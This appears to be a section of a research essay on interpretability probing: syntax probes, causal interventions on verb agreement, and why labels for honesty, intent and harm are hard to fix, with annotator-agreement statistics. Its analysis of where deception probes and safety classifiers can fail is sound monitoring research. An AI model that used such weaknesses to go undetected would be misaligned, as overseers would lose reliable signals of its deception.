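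The models' overall accuracies were within about ten points of each other, which left little variation for any probe to explain. Two further tests avoided this problem by comparing sentences within the same model. For four difficult sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the one link that mattered most, such as the link between "guests" and "donate". In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases. The other test compared the probe's tree scores for pairs that a model got right with its scores for pairs that the model got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose tree scores were significantly higher on the pairs they got right.

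A good probe score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar. Agarwal and colleagues add that this finding "preempts" the question of whether models use the representations that probes find. That goes too far, because choosing "donate" doesn't require a whole tree. The model only has to encode that the subject is plural and carry that information to the verb. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations.

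### Decodable and used

A model uses a decodable property only if its output depends on that information. Suppose the first two numbers in a model's activation are both 1 for a plural noun and both 0 for a singular noun, but later layers use only the first when choosing between "is" and "are". A probe could classify every noun correctly from either number, so its accuracy can't show which one the model uses. Intervening on each number would show this, because changing the first would flip the verb and changing the second would have no effect.

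Amnesic probing, an intervention that Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, erases a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. Erasing anything may do some damage, so the method also erases an equal number of random directions for comparison.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on BERT with more precise ways of erasing information. One of them, mean projection, takes the average activation of the words with a given label and the average of all other words, and erases the direction that joins the two averages. It does this for every label. BERT then had to fill in hidden words:

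| Property erased | Directions erased | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with random directions erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.0 | – |
| Dependency relation | 41 | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 45 | 34.2 | 56.7 |
| Broad part of speech | 12 | 48.6 | 56.9 |

Erasing random directions made almost no difference, while erasing grammatical information cost between 8 and 23 points. BERT therefore appears to use this information.

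The older erasing method, which trains one classifier after another and removes what each finds, passed the comparison with random directions only for broad part of speech. For dependency relations, it erased 738 directions from activations of 768 numbers, and accuracy fell to 17.0%. Erasing 738 random directions lowered accuracy further, to 9.2%. Without the random comparison, the fall to 17.0% would have looked like strong evidence that BERT uses dependency relations.

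Nuisance attributes complicate erasing as well as probing. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also ran a version in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. In that version, erasing the broad part of speech with mean projection lowered accuracy by 68 points on determiners, such as "the", but by only 5 on nouns and not at all on verbs. English has few determiners, so whatever marks a word as a determiner also narrows it down to a few candidates. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from erasing the word's identity rather than its grammar.

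### Tracing verb agreement

Research on verb agreement gives more specific evidence, because it follows one piece of grammatical information through the model. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, chooses between "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They identified a circuit, a small set of components that is responsible for most of this choice. The circuit has one attention head, which moves information between tokens, and 18 neurons, which are single units in the component that transforms each vector separately. Ten of the neurons respond strongly to plural subjects. The attention head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons affect which verb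 form the model prefers.

Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct verb's probability to the wrong verb's. The average was 3.48, which means the correct verb was about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. They then intervened in two ways.

First, they replaced the circuit's activations with their average over many sentences. The preference fell to 0.76, so the correct verb was only about twice as likely. The share of the preference that disappeared was

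(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

Second, they inserted the circuit's activations from the matching sentence with the other number, for instance putting those for "keys" into the sentence about a "key". The preference became −2.29, which makes the wrong verb about ten times as likely. Actually changing the subject would have moved it to −3.48, so the circuit produced

(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

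of the full change. The circuit had similar effects in sentences with relative clauses and in 80 examples adapted from Wikipedia, though it failed when the researchers added an adverb. They assembled it partly by hand and don't regard it as the model's complete mechanism for agreement.

The way the model handled agreement internally also changed during training, even though its behaviour stayed much the same. Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, reaching 99.0% accuracy, and finished at 94.8%. Two attention heads carried most of the agreement information at first, and a different head later took over. A probe or an intervention aimed at one component may therefore stop working after further training, even if the model still chooses the correct verb forms.

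Agreement can be controlled in larger models too. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports an axis for grammatical number in six models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to a Qwen2.5 model (32 billion). Moving the activations along this axis switched verbs between singular and plural.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a real example of the difference between information a probe can decode and information the model uses. They worked mainly with Pythia-70m, a much smaller relative of Pythia-1b, and split its vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a short list of components people can try to interpret. Removing "plural" features from a subject noun made the model produce singular verbs. But some of the features that marked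 plural nouns had no effect on the verb, so a probe could read number from features that play no part in agreement.

Even a successful intervention can mislead. Turning up one of Solinsky and Pakhomov's features at the end of a prompt strongly promoted plural verbs. But in a phrase like "The dogs that the woman sees", where the next verb has to agree with "dogs", the feature normally followed the number of "woman". They concluded that the model does not use the feature for this kind of agreement. An intervention can show that a feature can change the output, but to show that the model uses it for a particular purpose, researchers also have to check that the feature takes the right values without intervention. The same caution applies to experiments that steer a model along a supposed direction for truth.

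Evidence about one grammatical rule also may not apply to another. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) swapped the activations of individual components between pairs of similar sentences. Across seven constructions like "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of a later verb, the same few attention heads in Pythia-1b carried the relevant information. They found no shared mechanism across eight constructions with words like "any", which need a suitable context, such as the "no" in "No student liked any". This is perhaps because the rule for such words depends on meaning as well as structure.

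Kumon and Yanaka also compared simple swapping with a method that first learns the relevant direction from examples. The trained method gave unstable results on new vocabulary, while swapping gave consistent ones. Yao and colleagues used the trained method for one of their most striking results, that a single direction in the attention head's output carries nearly all of the head's effect on agreement. This makes that result less secure than their other findings about the circuit.

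### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 is true only in a narrower form than the argument from syntax needs. Language models represent some grammatical information, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, and use it to choose words. None of these experiments shows that a model uses a whole dependency tree, and a high tree score is not good evidence that it does. The evidence for the narrower claim is strong because the tests could have failed. BERT's lead could have vanished on nonsense words, and the verb could have stayed the same when researchers swapped the circuit's activations. In the second test, researchers could also judge the result without a probe, because grammar determines whether "is" or "are" is correct.

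## Why grammar has settled labels and honesty, intent and harm do not

In the verb agreement experiments, researchers knew the right answer before they looked inside the model. "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are", whatever the model computes. Nobody has such an answer for whether a model meant to mislead someone. Premise 4 of the argument from syntax depends on such answers, since it says the labels for honesty, intent and harm are good enough to find a representation and check it.

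### What makes syntax easy to label

A grammatical label can be determined from the words of a sentence and a written rule. For example, an English present-tense verb agrees in number with the main noun of its subject, such as "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used this rule to make about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia. They cut each sentence off before a present-tense verb and recorded whether the verb was singular or plural. They didn't have to find the subject, because the writer had already matched the verb to it. Labeling whole syntax trees requires trained annotators, who make mistakes and sometimes disagree, but they have a manual to consult.

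Syntax also provides many labels per sentence. "The dog that chased the cats barks" has seven words, which give seven parts of speech, six grammatical links and 21 distances between pairs of words. Agreement provides fewer labels. Only "barks" visibly agrees with its subject in that sentence, since "chased" has the same form for singular and plural subjects. Linzen and colleagues used one verb per sentence, but Wikipedia gave them plenty of sentences. A label for deception usually covers a whole answer, and somebody first has to set up a situation in which a model might deceive.

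Researchers studying grammar can also construct minimal pairs, which differ only in the feature under study, whenever they need them. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes a template with slots for 25 adjectives, 40 subject nouns, 88 other nouns and 180 pairs of verb forms. The template produced 2,800 pairs of sentences that differed only in the verb form. Between the subject and the verb were up to three attractors, which are nouns that differ from the subject in number. The labels were just as certain when the researchers replaced the subjects with the invented words "wug" and "wugs".

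Controlled examples matter because ordinary text is too easy a test. Linzen and colleagues trained one network on whole sentence beginnings and another on only the common nouns in them. The second network chose the wrong verb number in 4.2% of cases, since the nearest noun is usually the subject. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning its number differed from the subject's, the second network's error rate rose to 46.4%, compared with about 6% for the first.

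For most other language tasks, researchers can't build examples with such confidence. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, points out that nobody knows precisely how the right answer depends on the input, so the labels rest on annotators' interpretations, which may differ. Lying is even harder to label, because the same sentence, such as "I haven't seen your keys", can be a lie or an honest answer depending on what the speaker knows. Researchers have to change the situation instead of the wording, for instance by giving the model different instructions, and that can change more than whether the model is lying.

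Finally, predicting the next word rewards a model for tracking structure, although the evidence for this took time to appear. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues found that a network trained only on next-word prediction did worse than chance on the harder agreement cases, and concluded that this training was not enough. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues got high accuracy from the same type of network in four languages, and only slightly lower accuracy on sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) reviews this work and concludes that word prediction alone can teach a network a good deal about agreement. But *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models still do worse when a noun of a different number comes between the subject and the verb, perhaps because they rely on narrower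 patterns than the general rule.

In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) conclude from this reversal that one positive result shows that a kind of training can teach something, but no number of negative results shows that it can't. So word prediction might also teach a model to track its own honesty, though it is less obvious how that would improve its predictions. Tracking what a liar in a novel knows helps a model predict what the liar will say next, but this is information about the character's honesty, not the model's.

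Kulmizev and Nivre also warn against treating agreement as all of syntax. English agreement is an easy case even within grammar, because it is nearly always a choice between two forms. Models have had more trouble with richer agreement systems in other languages.

### Vagueness, dispute and hidden facts

People often call concepts like harm and honesty "fuzzy". The word covers three difficulties, and each needs a different remedy.

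A word is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* gives the example of cutting one head off a two-headed man. No investigation could settle whether he has been decapitated, because the meaning of the word doesn't cover his case. "Harmful advice" has borderline cases too. Somewhere between "most locks contain pins" and a full guide to opening a particular lock, advice becomes useful to burglars, but no single sentence marks the point. A researcher can still draw a line, but *Vagueness* explains that people judge such lines by whether they are simple, useful and close to ordinary usage, not by whether they are true. A yes-or-no label near the line therefore records the researcher's decision.

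A second difficulty is that people dispute the definition. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compared the statements "This picture is painted in oils" and "This picture is a work of art". Someone who rejects the first may think the paint is tempera, but both sides know what "painted in oils" means. People who disagree about the second may agree on every fact about the picture and still differ over what art is.

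Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy essentially contested. On his account, such a concept names a valued achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently by importance, and its standards can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side knows that others use the concept differently and defends its own use. He imagined a bowling championship with no points and no judges, in which one team concentrates on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best, and no facts about the matches would settle the argument. Gallie considered the objection that the teams are playing different games. He replied that they are competing for the same title if they all developed their styles by imitating the same model team or tradition.

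With a hidden fact, the question has an answer that people lack the means to find. The encyclopedia mentions murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin. Some became solvable when detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. Suppose a language model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The statement is a known falsehood if the model represents Canberra as the capital, and a mistake if it represents Sydney as the capital. The text is the same in both cases, and no definition will show which it is.

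All three difficulties affect each of the targets that safety researchers care about:

| Target | Vagueness | Dispute | Hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | How detailed can advice on locks be before it is harmful? | Is offensive speech a harm? | What does the user plan to do? |
| Lying | Is generous rounding a lie? | Does a lie require an intent to deceive? | What does the model represent as true? |
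| Intent | How firm must a plan be to count as an intention? | Does a foreseen side effect count as intended? | What is the model aiming at? |
| Values | How consistently must a model favour fairness to value it? | What does fairness require? | Would the model choose the same way in other situations? |

Harm is hard to label mainly because the term is vague and people disagree about what counts as harmful. People can't see the user's plans, but they can examine a request and its likely consequences without knowing anything about the model's internal state.

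The definition of lying is also in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats it as an open question whether lying is always a form of deceiving. The standard definition, as given in *Lying and Deception*, is that you lie if you say something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive, but several philosophers deny that the intent is necessary. A frightened witness might tell a court that he saw nothing, knowing that everyone there has watched a video of him at the scene. He says something he believes to be false but can't expect to fool anyone. Lying doesn't fit Gallie's account well, since it is hardly a valued achievement. A researcher can choose a definition and state it, but what the model represents as true will still be hidden.

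The main obstacle to labeling intent and values is that the relevant facts are hidden, and those facts may also be partly vague. The encyclopedia entry on vagueness says to expect borderline cases in unfamiliar situations, because people don't develop criteria they have never needed. People developed the word "belief" for humans and animals, so if a model answers "Canberra" to one wording of a question and "Sydney" to another, there may be no settled answer to what it believes. But the entry also warns against giving up the search for an answer too soon. One can find where a snake's tail begins by following the ribs, even though nothing may seem to determine the place.

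### Two conceptions of honesty

People value honesty but disagree about what it requires. Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, studied two conceptions of it in political speech. In what they call belief-speaking, speakers express their own beliefs and feelings, whether or not these are accurate. In truth-seeking, speakers look for accurate information and update their beliefs to match it.

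A politician might sincerely feel that crime is rising and say "Crime in this city is out of control", although reliable figures show that it has fallen for years. The statement is honest if honesty means saying what one feels to be true, but not if it means saying what the evidence supports. Two annotators could therefore agree on every fact about the speech and the speaker and still give the statement opposite labels.

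Lasser and colleagues scored more than 4.5 million tweets by members of the US Congress for their similarity to two lists of 37 keywords, one for honesty as belief-speaking and one for honesty as truth-seeking. More belief-speaking language was associated with links to less reliable websites among Republicans but not among Democrats. More truth-seeking language was associated with links to more reliable websites in both parties. A study of honesty and misinformation could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which conception of honesty it used.

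Researchers face the same choice with language models. A model whose training data ended before an election may name the previous president as the current one. That answer is honest if honesty means saying what one believes, but not if it means saying what the evidence supports. The definition of a known falsehood uses the first meaning, because it depends on what the model represents as false. This settles which meaning to use, but the label then depends on something researchers can't observe directly. Labels based on the evidence are easier to check, but a probe trained on them may detect errors instead of lies.

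### Rival theories of grammar

One objection is that linguists disagree about syntax too. According to Kulmizev and Nivre, hardly anyone disputes that sentences have a hierarchical structure, but theories differ over how to represent it, and converting from one theory to another usually loses information.

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, tested whether this affects probing. They compared two annotation schemes. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly to each other, while its surface-syntactic variant (SUD) gives a larger role to function words, such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs. The schemes differ on a sentence like "The dog has chased the cat from the room":

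| | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the tree | chased | has |
| Head of "from" | room | chased |
| Head of "room" | chased | from |

They trained structural probes on both schemes in 13 languages, using ELMo models and a multilingual version of BERT. The score was the percentage of words that the probe attached to the correct head. On average, UD trees fitted BERT better, by 3 points at layer 7 and by 4 points for a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, the gap exceeded 10 points at some layers. But in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, SUD trees fitted better at some layers.

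This doesn't establish that BERT represents sentences the way UD does, because the structural probe may handle tall trees badly. SUD trees are taller, with an average of 5.9 links on the longest path from the root, compared with 4.2 for UD, and UD's advantage tended to be larger in languages where the height difference was larger (a correlation of 0.82). SUD trees are not harder to learn in general, since ordinary parsers, which are trained to produce the trees, did almost equally well on the two schemes, scoring 89.9 and 89.6. A weakness with tall trees would also agree with Diego-Simón and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell for words deep in a tree. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) reports that the choice of linguistic theory also substantially changed the results of probing for semantic roles (who did what to whom).

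The objection is right about whole trees, because a high score shows that the activations fit one scheme, not that the scheme is correct. But this disagreement matters much less than the one over honesty. The researchers had SUD versions of the same UD trees, so they could see exactly where the two differed. The agreement label is the same under both schemes, since "the dog" takes "has" in each. Rival theories of grammar can also make different predictions that an experiment can test. Chen and Chin tested such predictions and found that probes trained on UD distances also picked up differences predicted by another theory, although the differences were only about 5% to 20% of the baseline distance.

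### What a convention can settle

If the rule in an annotation manual is that a preposition depends on its noun, that is the correct label in that scheme. Subject-verb agreement follows a wider convention, the usage of a community of speakers. British speakers often say "the team are" where Americans say "the team is", and each form is correct in its own variety of English.

A convention can also fix what "intends to deceive" means, but it can't make the phrase true of a particular model. Similarly, a convention can set the threshold for obesity at a body mass index of 30, but someone still has to weigh and measure the patient. There is no agreed way to measure a model's intentions. Suppose a manual told annotators to label every answer as deceptive if the model had been instructed to deceive. The annotators would agree perfectly, even about answers in which the model had ignored the instruction.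 The encyclopedia entry on vagueness makes the same point with the question of whether cutting off one of a two-headed man's heads decapitates him. Someone who answers by declaring that "decapitate" means "remove a head" has changed the question.

Harm lies between these cases. A company can settle the label "violates our policy" by deciding which requests its filter should block, but those may not be the requests that do harm.

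Grammatical labels are also easier to settle because they describe the text, while labels for intent describe the model. Researchers already know a sentence's parse tree when they test whether a model represents it. But to train a probe for intent, they first need to know something about the model's internal state, which is what they hope the probe will reveal.

Even in grammar, a settled label doesn't determine how a model represents the property. Textbooks divide nouns into singular and plural, but Solinsky and Pakhomov found signs that Pythia-70m marks only the plural, so that a noun without the mark counts as singular. The labels for singular and plural nouns are correct even if Solinsky and Pakhomov are wrong about the model, but researchers who are wrong about what a model intends will also label its intentions incorrectly.

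### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies their methods to computer systems. In the paper, a "construct" is an abstraction that people must infer from things they can observe, as when they infer a teacher's effectiveness from students' test scores. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the construct it is named after.

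One of their examples comes from American healthcare, where providers use statistical models to find the patients with the greatest needs and give them extra care. Many of these models predict the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's needs. People with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, because Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs. A model like this could predict the costs of new patients perfectly and still be a poor measure of need. Similarly, a deception probe whose labels record only which instruction the model received could predict those labels perfectly and still be a poor measure of deception.

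Jacobs and Wallach therefore recommend several further checks and treat validity as a matter of degree. Content validity is how fully a measure covers the construct. If the construct is essentially contested, as they believe fairness is, researchers should first say which understanding of it they are measuring. Discriminant validity is how well the measure avoids picking up other constructs. A deception probe would do poorly on this check if it gave high scores to all fiction.

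A measure has hypothesis validity if its scores support what people have good reason to expect. The keyword scores for honesty matched human raters' judgements of tweets fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.82 for belief-speaking and 0.77 for truth-seeking, but this did not guarantee sensible scores on another kind of text. When Lasser and colleagues applied them to *New York Times* articles, political articles scored lower on belief-speaking than science articles did, the opposite of what they had expected.

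A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures that researchers have already validated. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement can mislead if the measures share a flaw. Two scores for a defendant's risk of committing another crime may agree because both count arrests, which miss some crimes and include some innocent people. Two deception probes may also agree because researchers trained both on answers that a model gave when told to lie.

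## Label errors and disagreement among annotators

Researchers usually check a dataset by comparing annotators' labels, because they can do this without knowing the right answers. However, annotators can agree because they share a mistake. If two people label the same request differently, either one of them has made an error or the question has no single answer, and these two cases affect a probe differently.

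### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that two annotators label the same way. This overstates how well they agree, because some matches would happen by luck. Suppose that Ana and Ben each judge the same 100 requests:

| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: harmful | 20 | 10 |
| Ana: harmless | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 requests, and each of them calls 30% of the requests harmful. If they had chosen labels at random at that rate, both would have said "harmful" for 9% of requests (0.3 × 0.3) and "harmless" for 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would have agreed on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, it is

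κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but works for any number of annotators.

Both measures drop when one label is much more common than the other. If Ana and Ben had agreed on 2 harmful and 78 harmless requests, they would still match on 80%, but kappa would be only 0.05. Lopsided labels are common in safety research, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which concerns harm in counselling dialogues, a language model agreed with one human annotator on 86.8% of cases and with another on 80.0%, but kappa was 0.33 with the first and 0.39 with the second.

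### Agreement on grammar and on harm

Trained annotators agree closely about grammar. For *A Second Wave of UD Hebrew Treebanking and Cross-Domain Parsing* (Zeldes, Ordan and colleagues, 2022), two annotators independently labeled about 440 sentences from Hebrew Wikipedia. Before anyone resolved their differences, their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.95 for parts of speech and 0.96 for both the head of each word and the type of relation.

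In *AfriSUD*, Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026) built treebanks for nine African languages and could measure agreement between annotators in four. Kappa for relation types ranged from 0.77 in Kinyarwanda to 0.95 in Runyankore. The teams settled many unclear cases by convention. For instance, a Yorùbá sentence can have several auxiliaries, and the annotators agreed to treat the first as the head.

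In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured raw agreement on 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank, the newspaper text on which Hewitt and Manning trained their probes. Two annotators working from scratch chose the same head for 93.1% of words, and the same head and relation for 88.3%. After other annotators had reviewed each version separately, agreement rose to 94.2% and 90.3%, so some of the disagreements were slips. Even after review, experienced annotators differed on the head or relation of about one word in ten.

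Agreement about harm varies much more. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings from 104 people on each of 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Every rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe". *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports alpha for these ratings within demographic groups. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), people labelled prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports agreement on the harmfulness of AI answers, *Rating the Raters* (2026) on hate speech in comments, and *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) on intent.

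| What people labelled | Source | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of each word in Hebrew | Zeldes and colleagues | kappa | 0.96 |
| Grammatical relations in four African languages | Buzaaba and colleagues | kappa | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| Harmfulness of AI answers | *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | alpha | 0.80 |
| Hate speech in comments | *Rating the Raters* | alpha | 0.66 |
| Harm in difficult prompts | Ferrao and colleagues | kappa | 0.55 |
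| Safety of provoked conversations, within racial groups | Prabhakaran and colleagues | alpha | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| Intent | *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* | kappa | 0.08 to 0.25 |

The table exaggerates how much more annotators agree about grammar than about harm. Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose hard prompts, and the DICES raters were a purposely varied group judging provocative conversations. Prabhakaran and colleagues also suspect that alpha overcorrects for the two-to-one ratio of safe to unsafe ratings. Treebank annotators usually have long training and label mostly ordinary sentences. The figure of 0.80 shows that people can agree about harm, although it was only 0.53 for one AI model's answers.

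Comparisons within a single project are fairer because the annotators and the texts stay the same. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, annotators reached a kappa of at most 0.25 on intent, but the same annotators reached 0.74 to 0.82 on a clear-cut yes-or-no question. In *Rating the Raters*, alpha was 0.81 for whether a comment was respectful and 0.55 for whether it was dehumanising. The wording of the question therefore makes a large difference to agreement.

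People also disagree on some questions about language. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied ratings of AI answers in eight Indian languages. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.36 for both linguistic acceptability and whether an answer contained made-up information, and 0.47 for whether it met checkable requirements. Treebank annotators probably agree so well because they answer narrow questions using a manual, and not simply because the questions are about language.

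### Random errors

Random errors in the test labels lower a probe's measured AUROC even if the probe is right. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the items labelled positive are really negative, and a fraction *b* of the items labelled negative are really positive. Suppose also that the errors depend only on an input's true class, so that mislabelled harmful requests are, on average, like other harmful requests. Let *A* be the AUROC the probe would have with perfect labels.

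The AUROC compares items labelled positive with items labelled negative. Each pair falls into one of four cases, shown here with A = 0.98 and a = b = 0.25:

| Labels | How often this happens | Chance that the item labelled positive scores higher | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.5625 | A = 0.98 | 0.551 |
| Both wrong | ab = 0.0625 | 1 − A = 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Only the positive label wrong | a(1 − b) = 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.094 |
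| Only the negative label wrong | (1 − a)b = 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.094 |

If only one label is wrong, both items really belong to the same class, so each is equally likely to score higher. Adding up the four products gives

measured AUROC = (1 − a − b)A + (a + b)/2

or 0.74 in the example. An excellent probe would look mediocre because a quarter of the labels were wrong. The formula also follows from a more general result that Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, proved.

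Even a perfect probe, with A = 1, can only reach a measured AUROC of 1 − (a + b)/2. So if a probe has a measured AUROC of 0.95, a + b can be at most 0.10.

Random errors do the most damage when the target is rare, as deception usually is. If 100 of 1,000 answers are deceptive and an annotator mislabels a random 10% of each kind, the annotator will label 90 deceptive answers and 90 honest ones as deceptive. Half of the items labelled deceptive are then honest (a = 0.5), while only about 1% of those labelled honest are deceptive (b ≈ 0.01). No probe could have an expected AUROC above about 0.74 on these labels.

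Kappa gives a rough idea of where the ceiling is. If half the items are positive, and two annotators each make independent random errors at the same rate e in both classes, then kappa equals (1 − 2e)² and the ceiling for one annotator's labels is

1 − e = (1 + √κ)/2

The ceiling would be 0.87 with a kappa of 0.55, as on the difficult prompts, and 0.75 with a kappa of 0.25, the highest figure for intent in the table. These ceilings are only illustrative, because not all disagreement comes from random error.

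When errors in the training labels are random and a + b is below 1, the measured AUROC rises with the true one, so the probe that ranks best on the noisy labels also ranks best on the correct labels. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that this guarantee can fail when training optimises a substitute for the AUROC, such as the logistic loss that most linear probes use. But random errors don't consistently favour any wrong pattern, and they tend to average out with more data.

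Combining several annotators' labels also helps. If three people each mislabel a random quarter of the items, their majority vote is wrong only 16% of the time, which raises the ceiling from 0.75 to 0.84.

### Systematic errors

Errors are systematic when they depend on the input in a consistent way. If annotators label every request that mentions poison as harmful, including one from a parent asking how to store rat poison safely, a probe can learn this rule as easily as it can learn to recognise harm. More data from the same annotators would reinforce the rule, and a majority vote wouldn't help if they all made the same mistake. The held-out labels would also contain the mistake, so the probe could score an AUROC of 1.0. The formula's ceiling doesn't apply because these errors aren't random.

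Systematic errors also occur in syntactic annotation. Many projects save time by having people correct a parser's output instead of starting from scratch. Berzak and colleagues tested this with 360 sentences by learners of English. A parser called Turbo found the right head for 87.3% of words when scored against trees that people had drawn from scratch and others had reviewed. It scored 91.9% against trees that people had made by correcting its own output. A second parser, RBG, rose only from 87.2% to 89.2% on the same two sets, so the people correcting Turbo's output had left some of its particular mistakes in place. Judges who didn't know which set was which preferred the trees drawn from scratch in 64% of the cases where the heads differed.

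Annotators also agree more when they start from the same output. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Marcus and colleagues in which agreement on parts of speech was 92.8% when annotators worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a tagger's output. Some of that increase may come from real corrections and some from annotators accepting the same suggestions. High agreement in a treebank is therefore better evidence when the annotators worked independently. Of the four African languages with agreement figures, annotators started from a parser's output only for Yorùbá.

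Researchers often use language models to label harm, and these models can share mistakes too. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models' ratings of linguistic acceptability correlated with each other about as well as people's did (0.36), but only at 0.21 with people's ratings. On requirements that could be checked, the correlation between models and people rose to 0.42. Averaging more models moved the ratings toward what the models had in common, not toward what people thought. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), kappa between automatic safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, and the judges differed systematically. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. A probe trained on ShieldGemma's labels would probably acquire the same bias.

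Human labels for the difficult prompts show a similar pattern. Ferrao and colleagues took their prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, and their annotators' labels matched the original ones for only 72% of prompts. The mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts, such as those that disguise a request as fiction. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) likewise found that models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people. The formula's assumption that errors are independent of the input is thus often false for harm, because errors and disagreements cluster in particular kinds of text.

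### Interpreting poor transfer

A probe that does very well on familiar data but badly on unfamiliar data is more likely to have learned a systematic error or a nuisance attribute than to have been affected by random label errors. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's best high-stakes probe scored 0.996 on held-out messages, so the formula implies that a + b was at most 0.008 in those test labels. The probe's score fell to 0.774 on real conversations, and random label errors there could explain the fall only if about 22% of the labels in each class were wrong.

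Labels for a concept like harm could contain that many errors, but researchers can check. The ceiling applies to every probe, so they can train a new one on the unfamiliar dataset and test it on held-out examples from the same dataset. If it scores 0.95, the labels have few random errors, and the first probe's low score must have another cause.

The check cannot distinguish a systematic labeling error from a nuisance attribute. Annotators might have labeled harmless requests about poison as harmful, or they might have labeled every request correctly when only the harmful ones in the training data mentioned poison. Either way, a probe could learn to detect mentions of poison and would then fail on the same new requests. Someone has to read the training examples and judge whether the labels are right to tell which happened.

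A third possibility is that the model represents the target differently in the two kinds of text. The probe could then transfer badly even if every label were correct.

### What a majority vote discards

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement about safety. Annotators may make mistakes, such as judging the user's prompt instead of the model's reply. The policy may be unclear, as when it bans "offensive language" without specifying whether a teacher may quote it. Annotators may also have different values. Better training helps with mistakes and clearer wording helps with ambiguity, but neither would make people with different values agree, and a majority vote handles all three kinds of disagreement the same way.

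Majority voting also discards how divided people were. A request that 51 out of 100 people consider harmful gets the same label as one that all 100 consider harmful. Most projects have only three to five raters per item, so the label depends partly on which raters are chosen. If 40% of people consider a request harmful, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will label it harmful about 35% of the time. That label looks like an error because it contradicts the majority view of the population, but all three raters may have given their honest opinion.

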